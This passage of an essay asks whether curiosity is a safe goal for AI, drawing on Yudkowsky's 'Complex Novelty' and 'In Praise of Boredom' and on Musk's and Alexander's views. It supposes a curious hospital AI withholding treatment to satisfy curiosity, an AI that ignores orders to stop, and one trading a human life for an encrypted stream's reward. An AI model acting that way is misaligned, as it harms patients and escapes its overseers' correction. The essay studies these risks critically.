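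If so, curiosity makes an AI more capable but harder to align. An AI that runs a hospital might want to know how a rare disease develops when nobody treats it. If it seeks information only to help patients, it will ask this question when the answer could help them, and it will weigh the answer's value against the harm of finding out. If it is also curious for its own sake, it has a reason to withhold treatment. Designers who need this curiosity early in training would then have to remove it later or make sure something else outweighs it.

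### What kind of novelty is worth having

An AI could value novelty and still fill the universe with things we would consider repetitive. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) tries to identify which kind of novelty is valuable. It begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as a computer program and can edit his own mind. Peer has written hundreds of comic operas and contributed to group theory. Now he carves table legs, 162,329 so far, and has modified himself to find this completely absorbing. These dull objects score high because the observer has changed, not because they are a superstimulus for human curiosity.

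Yudkowsky objects that Peer learns nothing from his latest table leg that he didn't learn from earlier ones. Someone solving a first Rubik's Cube, however, can discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. A second cube is less fun, and even a four-by-four-by-four cube doesn't bring back the shock of the first. Yudkowsky writes that learning "uses up fun" and that the problems worth having are neither trivial nor impossible.

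This resembles learning progress, but it is measured in lessons instead of bits. An insight is deep if it makes many other problems easier, and two problems that teach the same lesson count roughly as one. *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky's 2009 sequel, adds that replaying a video-game level with slightly different colours is still repetition. The encrypted stream fails this test because changing the key is as superficial as changing the colours.

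Yudkowsky thinks the supply of lessons probably won't run out, because each insight brings previously impossible problems within reach. For example, group theory is easier to invent after solving a Rubik's Cube. He also points to the Busy Beaver function, because in the limit of infinite time, slightly larger machines keep behaving in ways that no earlier lesson predicts. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and concedes that an eternity spent on slightly larger machines doesn't sound exciting. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see how solving another irrelevant mathematics problem was any better than carving another table leg.

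That seems to me the hardest objection, because it applies even to lessons that are new and irreducible. Another commenter, on *In Praise of Boredom*, doubted that Yudkowsky's account describes the ordinary human idea of boredom, since many people happily repeat whatever brings them money and status. The account is better read as a proposal about which kinds of novelty we should want more of. Turning it into a formula would require defining when two lessons are the same.

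### Curiosity among other values

The best defence of a curious AI drops the claim that it should be maximally curious. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. A sympathetic AI with no capacity for boredom might find the best day anyone has ever had and give it to everybody again and again. Sympathy is needed too, because it would stop a curious AI from withholding help from some people so that they could serve as a control group.

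Musk's own proposal now includes goals besides curiosity. He told Patel that he would instruct Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he also wants to give AI American values such as freedom of thought, which raises the question he himself has asked about whose morality to choose. In 2023 he also worried that an AI trained to be good might easily flip into its opposite. Alexander sees little evidence for this and notes that a curious AI could flip too, into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

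Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal but says it can't be the whole strategy. For now, he would rather have AIs that follow orders. Someone could order such an AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI whose deepest goal is curiosity has no reason to obey.

Adding other values doesn't help much if the curiosity term can grow without limit. Suppose a designer adds human welfare to compression progress and counts one life as a trillion bits. An encrypted stream that yields a million bits of progress a second would reach a trillion in less than twelve days, so the AI would accept a death in exchange for two more weeks of the stream. Giving a life a higher value only means that the stream has to run longer to outweigh it. The definition therefore needs an upper limit on the total curiosity reward, or returns that diminish quickly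 enough to have the same effect.

With a low enough limit on curiosity, the AI's other values can outweigh it, and a bad definition is much less dangerous. But the AI could then reach the limit with encrypted streams alone. Its curiosity would have no further influence on what it did for people, and it would go back to giving them the same perfect day.
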